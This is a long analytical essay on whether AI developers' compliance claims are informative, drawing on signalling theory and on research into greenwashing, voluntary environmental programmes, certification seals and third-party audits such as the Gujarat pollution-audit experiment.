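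Readers are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on how they had done. Credence qualities provide almost no such feedback, so readers of compliance claims will probably keep making the same mistake.

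Unravelling also depends on sellers being unable to lie about what they disclose. Grossman's counterexample was a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify because "best" is too vague. The word "compliant" on its own is also too vague to verify. Where buyers can't verify quality, he suggested, sellers can guarantee an outcome that buyers will notice. A carmaker may struggle to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, which would be ruinous for a maker of bad cars.

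A comparable promise for a model would be to pay users' costs if a rightholder sued them over the training data. Developers who release weights under standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 instead disclaim warranties. In the acceptable use policy for Apertus, the two universities go further and ask users to indemnify them. A university that gives a model away earns no revenue from it to cover lawsuits against users, however clean its data, so Grossman's reasoning, under which the missing guarantee is a bad sign, is too harsh here.

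### When a false claim does not pay

A guarantee is a penalty that the seller accepts in advance. Courts, regulators and angry customers can impose one afterwards. A developer that knows its claim to be false, and cares only about the average payoff, will not make the claim if

*benefit < cost of making the claim + chance of detection × penalty*

Suppose that a false claim brings in business worth €2 million, costs nothing to make and carries a penalty of €15 million. The chance of detection must then exceed 2/15, or about 13%, to deter the developer. These figures are also illustrative, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If the authorities penalise only half of the false claims that are detected, the threshold rises to about 27%. If the penalty is only €1.5 million, even certain detection would not deter the developer, who would still gain €500,000. If detection also wiped out the €2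 million in business, the threshold would be about 12% at the original penalty.

The condition determines how many non-compliant developers make the claim, and therefore how informative it is. Suppose their gains from a false claim are spread evenly between zero and 4 million euros, and the penalty stays at 15 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the average penalty is 0.75 million, and about 81% of them would still gain by making the claim. With a 24% chance, the average penalty is 3.6 million, and only 10% would. If 30% of developers comply and 90% of those say so, as before, a reader who sees a claim should put the chance that it is true at about 32% in the first case and about 79% in the second. The reader doesn't have to check anything, because the risk of being caught by someone else deters false claims.

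A 13% chance is just enough to deter the average non-compliant developer, who has 2 million to gain. About half of the non-compliant developers would still make the claim, and belief would reach only about 44%.

Penalties have less effect on developers who believe their own false claims, though they may lead these developers to check more carefully before making a claim. Penalties may also frighten compliant developers into saying nothing, especially where the law is unclear, which makes true claims rarer as well as false ones.

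### The sceptic's argument

Someone who distrusts all self-declared compliance can now put the case precisely:

1. Claiming compliance costs a developer nothing.
2. Readers cannot check the claim.
3. Nobody punishes a false one.
4. So compliant and non-compliant developers make the claim equally often, and it carries no information.

The conclusion also assumes that developers say whatever serves their interests. People in experiments are somewhat more honest than that. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested Sobel and Crawford's theory in the laboratory. Senders conveyed less as their interests diverged from the receiver's, as predicted, but their costless messages were consistently more informative than the theory allows. It is hard to know how far this applies to a company where marketing staff write the claim and lawyers edit it. Some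 developers surely hesitate to publish an outright lie, which would raise the likelihood ratio slightly above 1.

If a compliance claim carries no information, it should not change a reader's estimate of whether the developer complies. If 30% of developers comply, a reader who sees such a claim should still put the chance that this developer complies at 30%. The claim is not evidence of non-compliance, though sceptics sometimes treat it as such.

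Writing a compliance claim on a model card costs nothing. Following Spence, the claim carries information when the developer has also done something visible that would have cost a non-compliant developer more. Training only on permitted data does not qualify by itself. It can be expensive because it means giving up useful text, but outsiders can't see whether a developer has done it. A developer can ignore every opt-out, avoid that expense, and still claim to have respected them all.

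Outsiders can see whether a developer has published its training data, and publishing probably costs a non-compliant developer more because it gives evidence to every rightholder with a grievance. Suppose, for illustration, that being believed is worth 2 million euros, preparing and hosting the data costs 0.5 million, and a developer with infringing data can expect another 3 million in legal claims. Only the compliant developer would then publish. The sceptic's first premise therefore fails when a developer publishes the data with its claim.

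Published training data is good evidence about a developer's copyright practice, but a refusal to publish is weak evidence of a breach, particularly from a company. Suppose a compliant company would gain 2 million by publishing but lose 2.5 million, made up of 0.5 million in other costs and 2 million for the loss of a commercial secret. It will stay silent, as infringers do, while a university with no such secret will publish. The decision to publish therefore partly reflects what kind of organisation made the model, which readers already know.

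Developers who disclose their training data also open themselves to criticism that silent developers escape. Readers can spot the apparent conflict between the Apertus audio data and the project's licence policy only because the Swiss National AI Institute listed its datasets. Mistral keeps its datasets secret, so nobody can check them for a similar conflict. If readers criticise only the developers whose disclosures reveal such problems, compliant developers also have less reason to disclose. Some infringing developers might also publish a cleaned-up version of the data they used, so disclosure is informative only to the extent that the published files can be linked to the actual training run.

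Signing the Code of Practice is a weaker signal than it looks, because nearly all of the cost comes from doing what the Code requires. Until enforcement is likely, a company that intends to ignore the Code expects to pay much less after signing than one that intends to comply. This is the reverse of Spence's condition for a credible signal.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test some of the developer's claims about it. Anyone with the hardware could catch an inflated refusal rate for Large 4, which gives readers some reason to believe Mistral's figure even if they never run the tests. Buyers may infer from a precise figure that somebody could verify it, as Dranove and Jin remark, and trust it for that reason. That inference is sound for a refusal rate on public tests, but not for an equally precise figure about secret training data, such as the share of pages that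 a developer removed.

The sceptic's other two premises, that readers cannot check claims and that nobody punishes false ones, are empirical. They may hold for some claims on a model card but not for others.

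## What research on voluntary programmes and greenwashing found

Companies made unchecked environmental claims long before anyone made similar claims about AI models. In a few industries, researchers have compared the environmental claims with pollution records and inspectors' files, so there is evidence on how often, and under what conditions, companies do what they claim.

### Forms of greenwashing

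*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines greenwashing as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. Companies with good or bad records may advertise or keep quiet, so someone who sees only the advertising can't tell which companies are greenwashing. Similarly, readers of a model card can't tell from the word "compliant" alone whether the model meets the safety requirements.

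Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwashing as publishing true good news and withholding the bad. One of their examples is a cruise line that pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment but had installed it on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where the law was strict. They also describe a US government programme in which electricity companies reported cuts in greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2003 while their total emissions rose. This was legal because the rules let a company report only its successful projects. The Hot or Cool Institute's *Greenwashing* uses a more general definition that covers "selective or deceptive communication".

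The table sets out the main forms, with invented AI equivalents.

| Form | Environmental example | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | "Ozone friendly" on an aerosol containing ozone-depleting chemicals | A refusal rate that nobody measured |
| Vagueness | "Eco-friendly", with no detail | "Compliant", with no rule named |
| Selective disclosure | The cruise line's three ships | Results from only the tests that went well |
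| Symbolic adoption | Joining an industry code and running the plants as before | Signing a code and training models as before |

Critics of AI companies have coined terms similar to "greenwashing", including "safety-washing" and "open-washing". Liesenfeld accused Mistral of the latter. Symbolic adoption is the hardest form to spot from outside because the company really has joined the code.

### How many green claims mislead

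The European Commission states on its page *Green claims* that 53% of green claims give vague, misleading or unfounded information and that 40% have no supporting evidence. Both figures match the results in *Environmental claims in the EU*, a consultants' study for the Commission by McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues (2020). Neither figure applies to green claims in general.

In the first of two stages, the consultants' assessors screened 1,305 products and services in web shops and 1,616 advertisements across 15 EU countries. They found an explicit environmental claim, meaning text or a logo, on 35% of them. The assessors also made quick, subjective judgements about whether claims were misleading, and 23% of all the items had at least one claim that seemed potentially misleading, about two-thirds of those with an explicit claim.

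In the second stage, legal experts spent about a day on each of 150 claims and judged 80 of them misleading, which is where the Commission's 53% comes from. But the consultants had given priority to claims that the first assessors already considered misleading, and had mostly passed over official labels. The 40% comes from the 61 claims that the experts judged unsubstantiated. In most of those cases the company had offered some evidence, but the experts found it incomplete or unpersuasive, so the phrase "no supporting evidence" is too strong.

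A claim counted as misleading if it was unclear, inaccurate or unsubstantiated. The experts found 54 claims unclear, 47 inaccurate and 61 unsubstantiated, with 31 failing on all three counts. Of the misleading claims, 33 were accurate as far as the experts could tell, and 12 of these also had adequate evidence, so their only fault was vague wording. A vague claim is therefore poor evidence that a product is either good or bad. Milk advertised as "naturally from Ireland", for instance, turned out on investigation to be organic.

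Specialist knowledge also changed some verdicts. In Italy, an assessor accepted synthetic shoes sold as "eco-leather", but the legal expert knew that Italian rules reserve the term for certain products of animal origin. Most people who read "AI Act compliant" also lack the legal knowledge to judge the claim. However, vague claims were hard to judge even for specialists, and different experts sometimes reached opposite verdicts on very similar wording.

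Broad definitions can make greenwashing look almost universal. Lyon and Maxwell cite a 2009 survey in which TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, found at least one of its greenwashing "sins" in 98% of 2,219 products with green claims. One sin was advertising a single green feature without mentioning the product's environmental problems. Nearly every advertisement does something like that, so a test this strict barely separates good products from bad.

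### Responsible Care, a code without sanctions

To find out whether a voluntary promise changes what a company does, researchers need a measure of its conduct that doesn't come from its advertising. Such a measure exists for the US chemical industry, where larger plants have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987.

The chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Public opinion of chemical companies was collapsing, partly because of the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Every member had to join. Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on emissions. A company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less office paper. Each member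 assessed its own progress once a year, the chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but by the end of the 1990s it had never done so for that reason.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

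Raw emissions would have been misleading, because a large plant releases more than a small one and some chemicals are far more toxic than others. King and Lenox therefore proceeded in three steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the EPA's thresholds for reporting spills. The threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for relatively harmless ones, so a pound of the former counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the latter.
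2. For each narrow branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release.
3. They took the gap between actual and expected releases as the plant's relative performance, and averaged the gaps across each company's plants.

Companies that joined Responsible Care were larger and better known than those that didn't. They were also dirtier than their peers in the same line of business, and they did more of their business in dirty lines. A plant whose owner had joined was therefore likely to be slightly dirtier than similar plants.

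King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster after joining, although faster improvement was the programme's purpose. In their main comparison, members' relative performance improved more slowly than non-members'. When they allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed improvement.

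Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could truthfully advertise a large reduction since joining, but many companies that never joined had also made large reductions. To judge a claim of progress, a reader needs to know what comparable companies achieved.

King and Lenox point out some weaknesses in their data. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Data on toxic releases also don't measure worker safety or emergency planning, which the codes covered. Members may have done better in those areas.

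### ISO 14001, a standard with outside audits

ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996. It sets no limits on emissions either, and it doesn't require a company to show that it obeys the law. A facility reviews its environmental practices, writes a plan, assigns responsibilities and prepares to correct problems. An outside firm then usually audits and certifies the facility, and returns each year. Around 2000, setting up the system and paying for the first audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. The standard also permits self-declaration, although ISO strongly encourages outside audits.

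Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 US facilities subject to clean air rules. By December 2001, 151 of the facilities had a certificate. For each facility, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as out of compliance.

Facilities choose whether to seek a certificate, so a difference in compliance between certified and uncertified facilities could reflect which facilities join rather than the effect of joining. Potoski and Prakash first estimated each facility's probability of joining from its size, emissions, inspections, past compliance and surroundings. They then estimated the effect of certification, correcting for unmeasured traits that might influence both joining and compliance. They concluded that certification reduced the time facilities spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

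The unadjusted difference is only about four days a year, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Most of the 25 days comes from the statistical adjustments. If the 25-day estimate is right, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without the certificate, which would make them unusually poor performers. That is possible, since facilities with middling records were more likely to join than those with very good or very bad ones. But the adjustments rely on assumptions that are hard to test, such as that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing its decision to join.

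The paper's averages are also inconsistent. Its summary statistics give a mean of 11.4% for all 3,709 facilities, but the text gives the same figure for certified facilities alone. Because only 4% of facilities were certified, the overall mean should be close to 12.5%, so the size of the effect is less reliable than its direction.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | A trade association | An international standards body |
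| Who checked | The company itself | Usually an outside auditor, every year |
| Which companies or facilities joined | Larger, better-known and dirtier companies | Larger, more often inspected facilities with middling records |
| What researchers measured | Toxic emissions | Compliance with clean air rules |
| Result | No faster improvement than non-members | About 25 fewer days a year out of compliance |

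Potoski and Prakash attribute the difference to outside audits, but only as a conjecture, based on interviews in which managers and regulators described audits as a safeguard against shirking. The programmes also differed in other ways, and the two studies measured different outcomes. Potoski and Prakash partly addressed the mismatch in outcomes in a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, where they found that ISO 14001 members also pollute less on average.

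Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified companies in China chose how closely to follow the standards, based partly on whether customers monitored them and were likely to impose sanctions. Without that pressure, a company could be certified and still adopt a standard only symbolically.

By October 2002 the association had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

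### Companies that report their own violations

Some companies make their promises directly to a regulator. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, the agency can reduce or waive certain penalties for a company that reports its own violation and commits to policing itself. These commitments are closer to a compliance claim than programme membership is, because each company promises to obey particular laws.

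In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the US Clean Air Act to find out when companies keep such promises. Facilities that committed to policing themselves did comply better, but only under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, watching them worked better than warning them. Facilities with poor past records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement.

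Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether self-reporting a violation is a good sign about a company. Regulators evidently thought so, because they moved inspections and other enforcement away from companies that self-reported. The companies largely justified this trust by improving both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. In a 2008 working-paper version, they found strong evidence of these effects only among facilities with clean records, and none among facilities with a history of problems.

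These results give little reason to believe a developer that simply calls its model compliant. A company that reports a violation gives the regulator evidence against itself, and one with many more violations to hide has reason to avoid the attention. In AI, the closest equivalent would be a developer telling the AI Office about opted-out pages it found in its own training data. Going by the US results, a regulator could reasonably treat such a report as a good sign from a developer with a clean record, but should be more careful with one that has broken rules before.

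### When punishing half-truths leads to silence

Delmas and Burbano considered lax and uncertain regulation the main cause of greenwashing. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, brought 37 cases over environmental claims between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. Campaign groups partly made up for the lack of enforcement by exposing greenwashers in the press. Lyon and Maxwell showed that punishing greenwashing more can also make some companies say less.

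Their model works as follows:

1. A company has two activities, and each turns out well or badly for the environment.
2. The manager may or may not have learned how each one turned out.
3. The manager can publish a result or withhold it, but can't lie about it.
4. Investors don't know what the manager knows. They value the company according to what it publishes and what they expect of it.
5. An activist looks into companies that publish only good news, and punishes those that have hidden bad news.

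The interesting case is a manager who knows that one activity went well and the other badly. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a good result is worth 1 to investors and a bad one 0. Managers have a 50% chance of learning each result, and a manager who publishes the good result and hides the bad one faces an expected penalty of 0.9. Investors know that one company's activities turn out well 80% of the time and another's 30%.

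| What the manager publishes | Value if 80% usually go well | Value if 30% usually go well |
|---|---|---|
| Only the good result, with no activist | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| Only the good result, with an activist | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nothing, with an activist | 1.27 | 0.35 |

With no activist, both managers publish the good result and hide the bad one. Investors suspect this, so they value the better company's missing result at 0.67 instead of 0.8, but both managers still do better by hiding the bad result than by publishing it.

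The activist makes it unprofitable to publish the good result and hide the bad one. At the company with poor prospects, silence would look very bad to investors, so the manager publishes both results. At the company with good prospects, investors assume that a silent manager probably hasn't learned the results yet, and they still expect good ones. Silence is worth 1.27 there, compared with 1.00 for publishing both results, so the manager publishes neither. In the full model, Lyon and Maxwell likewise found that activist pressure leads companies with poor expected performance to disclose more and deters companies with high expected performance from disclosing anything.

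They also found that a good environmental management system reduces the incentive to greenwash. Suppose managers in the example learn 90% of results instead of half, and investors know this. Silence is then worth only 0.57 even at the better company, because a manager who says nothing is probably hiding something, so both managers publish everything. For AI developers, this is a reason to keep records of training data even if nobody outside reads them, since a developer known to keep such records can't plausibly plead ignorance. The AI Act's open-source exemption from technical documentation works against this.

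The evidence from real companies is more favourable to scrutiny. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) studied 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. It looked for selective disclosure, in which a company reports its relatively harmless impacts and leaves out the damaging ones, which gives an impression of openness. Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively than others, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms.

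This result is compatible with the model because investors expect little from heavy polluters, and Lyon and Maxwell predict that such companies will disclose more under pressure. However, less selective disclosure isn't necessarily more disclosure, because a company that reports nothing isn't being selective either. If critics attack only the AI developers that disclose their data, the model implies that developers with good reputations are the most likely to stop disclosing.

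### What carries over to AI developers

King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care because a law required every large plant to report its releases and the EPA had already ranked chemicals by how dangerous a spill would be. They wrote that in many industries such a study "would be almost impossible". It would be impossible today for most safety properties of AI models, because two testers can get different refusal rates from the same model, and there is no agreed scale for comparing a model that helps with a cyberattack with one that gives dangerous medical advice. Nobody can therefore calculate whether the companies that signed the Paris Call have safer models than their peers, as King and Lenox did for chemical plants.

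Claims about documents and data are easier to measure. A researcher could record which developers published the required summary on time, or search open training sets for pages from websites that had blocked crawlers. The research on pollution is a better guide to legal claims of this kind than to claims that a model is safe.

Statistical studies of AI developers would also have few companies to compare. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 facilities, and their estimate of the effect of ISO 14001 still had a margin of error nearly as large as the effect. Far fewer organisations develop general-purpose models, so a study of them could easily miss a real effect of signing a code.

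A clean record was the best predictor of which US facilities would keep their promises, but AI developers have hardly any record under rules this new. A developer with no known violations may never have been inspected. A history of keeping other promises, such as Mistral's promise to release the weights of Large 4, is a poor substitute because those promises were easy for anyone to check and breaking them would have been embarrassing.

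The incentives to join a voluntary programme carry over much better. A code under which members assess their own procedures appeals to well-known companies with a reputation to protect, whether or not they intend to change. The Paris Call fits this description closely and its commitments are loosely worded, so the experience with Responsible Care is a reason to expect little from a signature on it.

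The EU's Code of Practice has stronger oversight, at least for systemic-risk models, because it provides for outside evaluators and the AI Office can enforce the underlying law. King and Lenox noted a similar arrangement in US nuclear power, where the industry's own safety body was reportedly very successful. A government regulator backed that body and could inspect plants and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. The strength of the comparison will depend on how often the AI Office checks compliance. The facilities in Potoski and Prakash's study averaged about two government inspections each in 1995 and 1996.

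## When an outside certifier adds information

Potoski and Prakash suspected that ISO 14001 worked because outside auditors visited every year. But some outside certifiers never look at the product, and others depend for their income on the company they are judging. Several well-documented cases show when a certifier tells buyers something they didn't know. The first is a label that for years used hardly any outside checks.

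### A label built on makers' own figures

Energy Star is a voluntary US government label for products that use less energy than comparable ones. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented four manufacturers, gave them websites and rented mailboxes, and applied for the label for 20 nonexistent products with made-up efficiency figures. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), the programme approved 15 of them, rejected 2 and had not answered on the other 3 when the investigation ended.

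The programme approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, which GAO had described as "easy on your electric bill". An automated system accepted the efficiency figures as plausible, and officials admitted that probably nobody had read the description. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. When GAO claimed its dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than the best one on the list, an official asked whether the figure was right and accepted an email saying it was.

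The programme required a check by an independent third party for only four of the products.

| | Approved | Rejected | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's own figures were enough (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Third-party check required (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The requirement for an outside check caught a false claim only when somebody contacted the outside tester. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after they contacted the institute that had supposedly tested it and learned that it hadn't. They approved the air cleaner in the second row, which GAO had illustrated with a photograph of a space heater with a feather duster attached. GAO left the form's field for a safety test file number blank and confirmed by email that the product met the standard, and nobody contacted the laboratory.

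GAO did not measure how many real products fell short of their figures, so most labels could still have been accurate if most manufacturers were honest. The programme also relied on checks after a product went on sale, which GAO did not test. Competitors sometimes measured each other's appliances. Their complaints about LG's refrigerators eventually led the Department of Energy to order LG to remove the label from some of them.

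The Environmental Protection Agency, which ran the programme with the Department of Energy, had already announced in December 2009 that independent laboratories would test most kinds of product before certification. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes a wider overhaul after the embarrassing GAO report. Since 2011, manufacturers have been able to use the label only after an independent body certifies each product using results from a laboratory that the agency recognises.

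### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

A certifier that does little checking can make buyers worse informed than they would be with no certifier. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, an American organisation that charged them up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their own accounts of their practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, asked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

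Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited and tested websites. The software gave each web form its own email address so that it could trace any junk mail to the site responsible. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman compared these results with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million of the most popular sites. He disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

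SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with the seal as untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, meaning that trustworthy sites were less than half as likely as untrustworthy ones to carry the seal. Seeing the seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious, although about 95% of the sites that displayed it passed the tests.

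Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the applicants with the most to hide are the keenest to apply. Sites with nothing to hide had less need of the seal. Bad sites could get it about as easily as good ones, so it failed Spence's condition for a useful signal.

The seal was still a bad sign when Edelman looked only at sites with web forms or downloads, so the result probably isn't explained by TRUSTe's members running complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send or ban spyware from its downloads, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. This makes the study a poor measure of whether TRUSTe enforced its rules, though it is still a reasonable way to check whether the seal meant what visitors probably thought.

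TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first. That may well be true, but a certifier can turn away some applicants, make the rest rewrite their privacy policies, and still certify a site that spams its users. TRUSTe's follow-up was also weak. Edelman found reports of only two revoked certificates in ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of 3,416 complaints it received after January 2003 required a member to change anything. The FTC (2015) later settled a complaint alleging that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised between 2006 and 2013.

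BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, offered a rival seal and evaluated applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, too few to prove that the seal was a good sign. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for this seal was also negative, though not statistically significant. The extra checking led to a backlog of applications, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

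Edelman also found that the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% two years later and 3.4% in January 2006. He had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate, but it fits his theory that reputable founding members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could then buy. The first few developers to get a new AI certificate may therefore be a poor guide to how trustworthy later holders will be.

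### Why a certifier may choose to reveal little

Even a certifier that measures quality perfectly and never lies may prefer not to publish all it finds. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a monopoly certifier can make the most money by revealing only whether a product exceeds some minimal standard.

A simple version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose products are worth anything from €0 to €100 to buyers, with every value equally common. Only the seller knows what a particular product is worth. The certifier charges everyone the same fee.

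1. If the certifier publishes exact values, its best fee is €25. Sellers with products worth more than €50 pay it. The others sell without a certificate for €25, the average value of what they offer. The certifier collects €25 from half the sellers, or €12.50 per product on the market.
2. If it gives every applicant the same certificate, and buyers assume that a product without one is worthless, every seller has to apply. Certified products then sell for their average value of €50, and the certifier can charge almost all of that. It earns about four times as much, and buyers learn nothing.

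Every product in this example is worth selling, so the minimal standard is zero. If some products did more harm than good, the certifier would screen out only those.

The result depends on buyers assuming the worst about anything uncertified. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) make the same assumption in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* to show how a certifier can maximize its profit. Readers of model cards don't assume this, since most AI models have no certificate and people use them anyway. An AI certifier therefore has much less power over developers than Lizzeri's monopolist has over sellers. But it has a similar reason to keep its standards low, because strict grading would drive away applicants who expect to do badly.

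Pollrich and Strausz also found that the way a certifier charges affects how much it reveals. If the fee can rise with the grade, the certifier can publish exact grades and still collect the maximum profit. With a flat fee, it can earn that much only by lumping good and bad products together, because sellers of poor products won't pay much for an accurate certificate. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators proposed flat fees for credit rating agencies, since an agency that earns more from good ratings has a reason to inflate them, but in this model flat fees make certificates vaguer. However, the model assumes that certifiers don't cheat, so it leaves out the inflated ratings that worried regulators.

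Sellers may also prefer a coarse test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, concluded that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate markets where sellers choose the test. Energy Star fits this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, point out that this voluntary label shows only that an appliance met the standard, whereas the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its actual energy use. An AI developer choosing between a published score and a plain badge would probably choose the badge, as appliance makers did.

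A pass/fail certificate still has some use. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve their products, though less than if buyers could see quality for themselves. In Lizzeri's original model, competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know about quality. That result depends on certifiers reporting truthfully. Competing for customers who want a favourable report can lead certifiers to reveal less.

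### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, competition between auditors produced cheap and false reports. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants have had to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

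Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 233 plants came under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
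2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, so the plant no longer paid.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The median visit came ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

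Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors didn't know about these visits, so the researchers could see how honest auditing was under those rules.

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant across all pollutants. For particles in chimney smoke, they reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit, but back-checks found 59% above it. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, where they looked compliant without looking suspiciously good. Auditors put 73% of particle readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range.

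| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Planned back-checks | None | 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as compliant | About 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the back-checks found. In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more pollution at plants under the new ones, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change.

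Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution themselves and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from their research network, J-PAL, puts the fall at 28% for air and water pollutants together. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the overall effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

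The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a reading slightly over the limit, but it took one of these steps over 70% of the time for readings more than ten times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences. Likewise, if nobody acts on an accurate audit of an AI developer, it might inform readers without changing what the developer does.

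The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. It also can't separate the effect of who paid the auditors from the effect of how much they were paid, because the new fee was nearly double the old one. There is some weaker evidence on the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. When the bonus began, reported pollution rose sharply at plants under the new rules but not at the other plants, though other things could have changed at the same moment. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, which suggests they feared being caught there too.

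Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts probably need each other. If nobody repeated the measurements, an auditor could accept the higher pay and keep inventing numbers. Even with back-checks, a reputation for leniency would bring in work if plants still chose their auditors. This is plausible, so anyone who copies only one part shouldn't expect the same result. This dependence also explains why a flat fee worked in Gujarat, although it makes certificates vaguer in Pollrich and Strausz's model. Gujarat's auditors had to report numbers on a fixed form, so they couldn't respond to the fee by reporting less.

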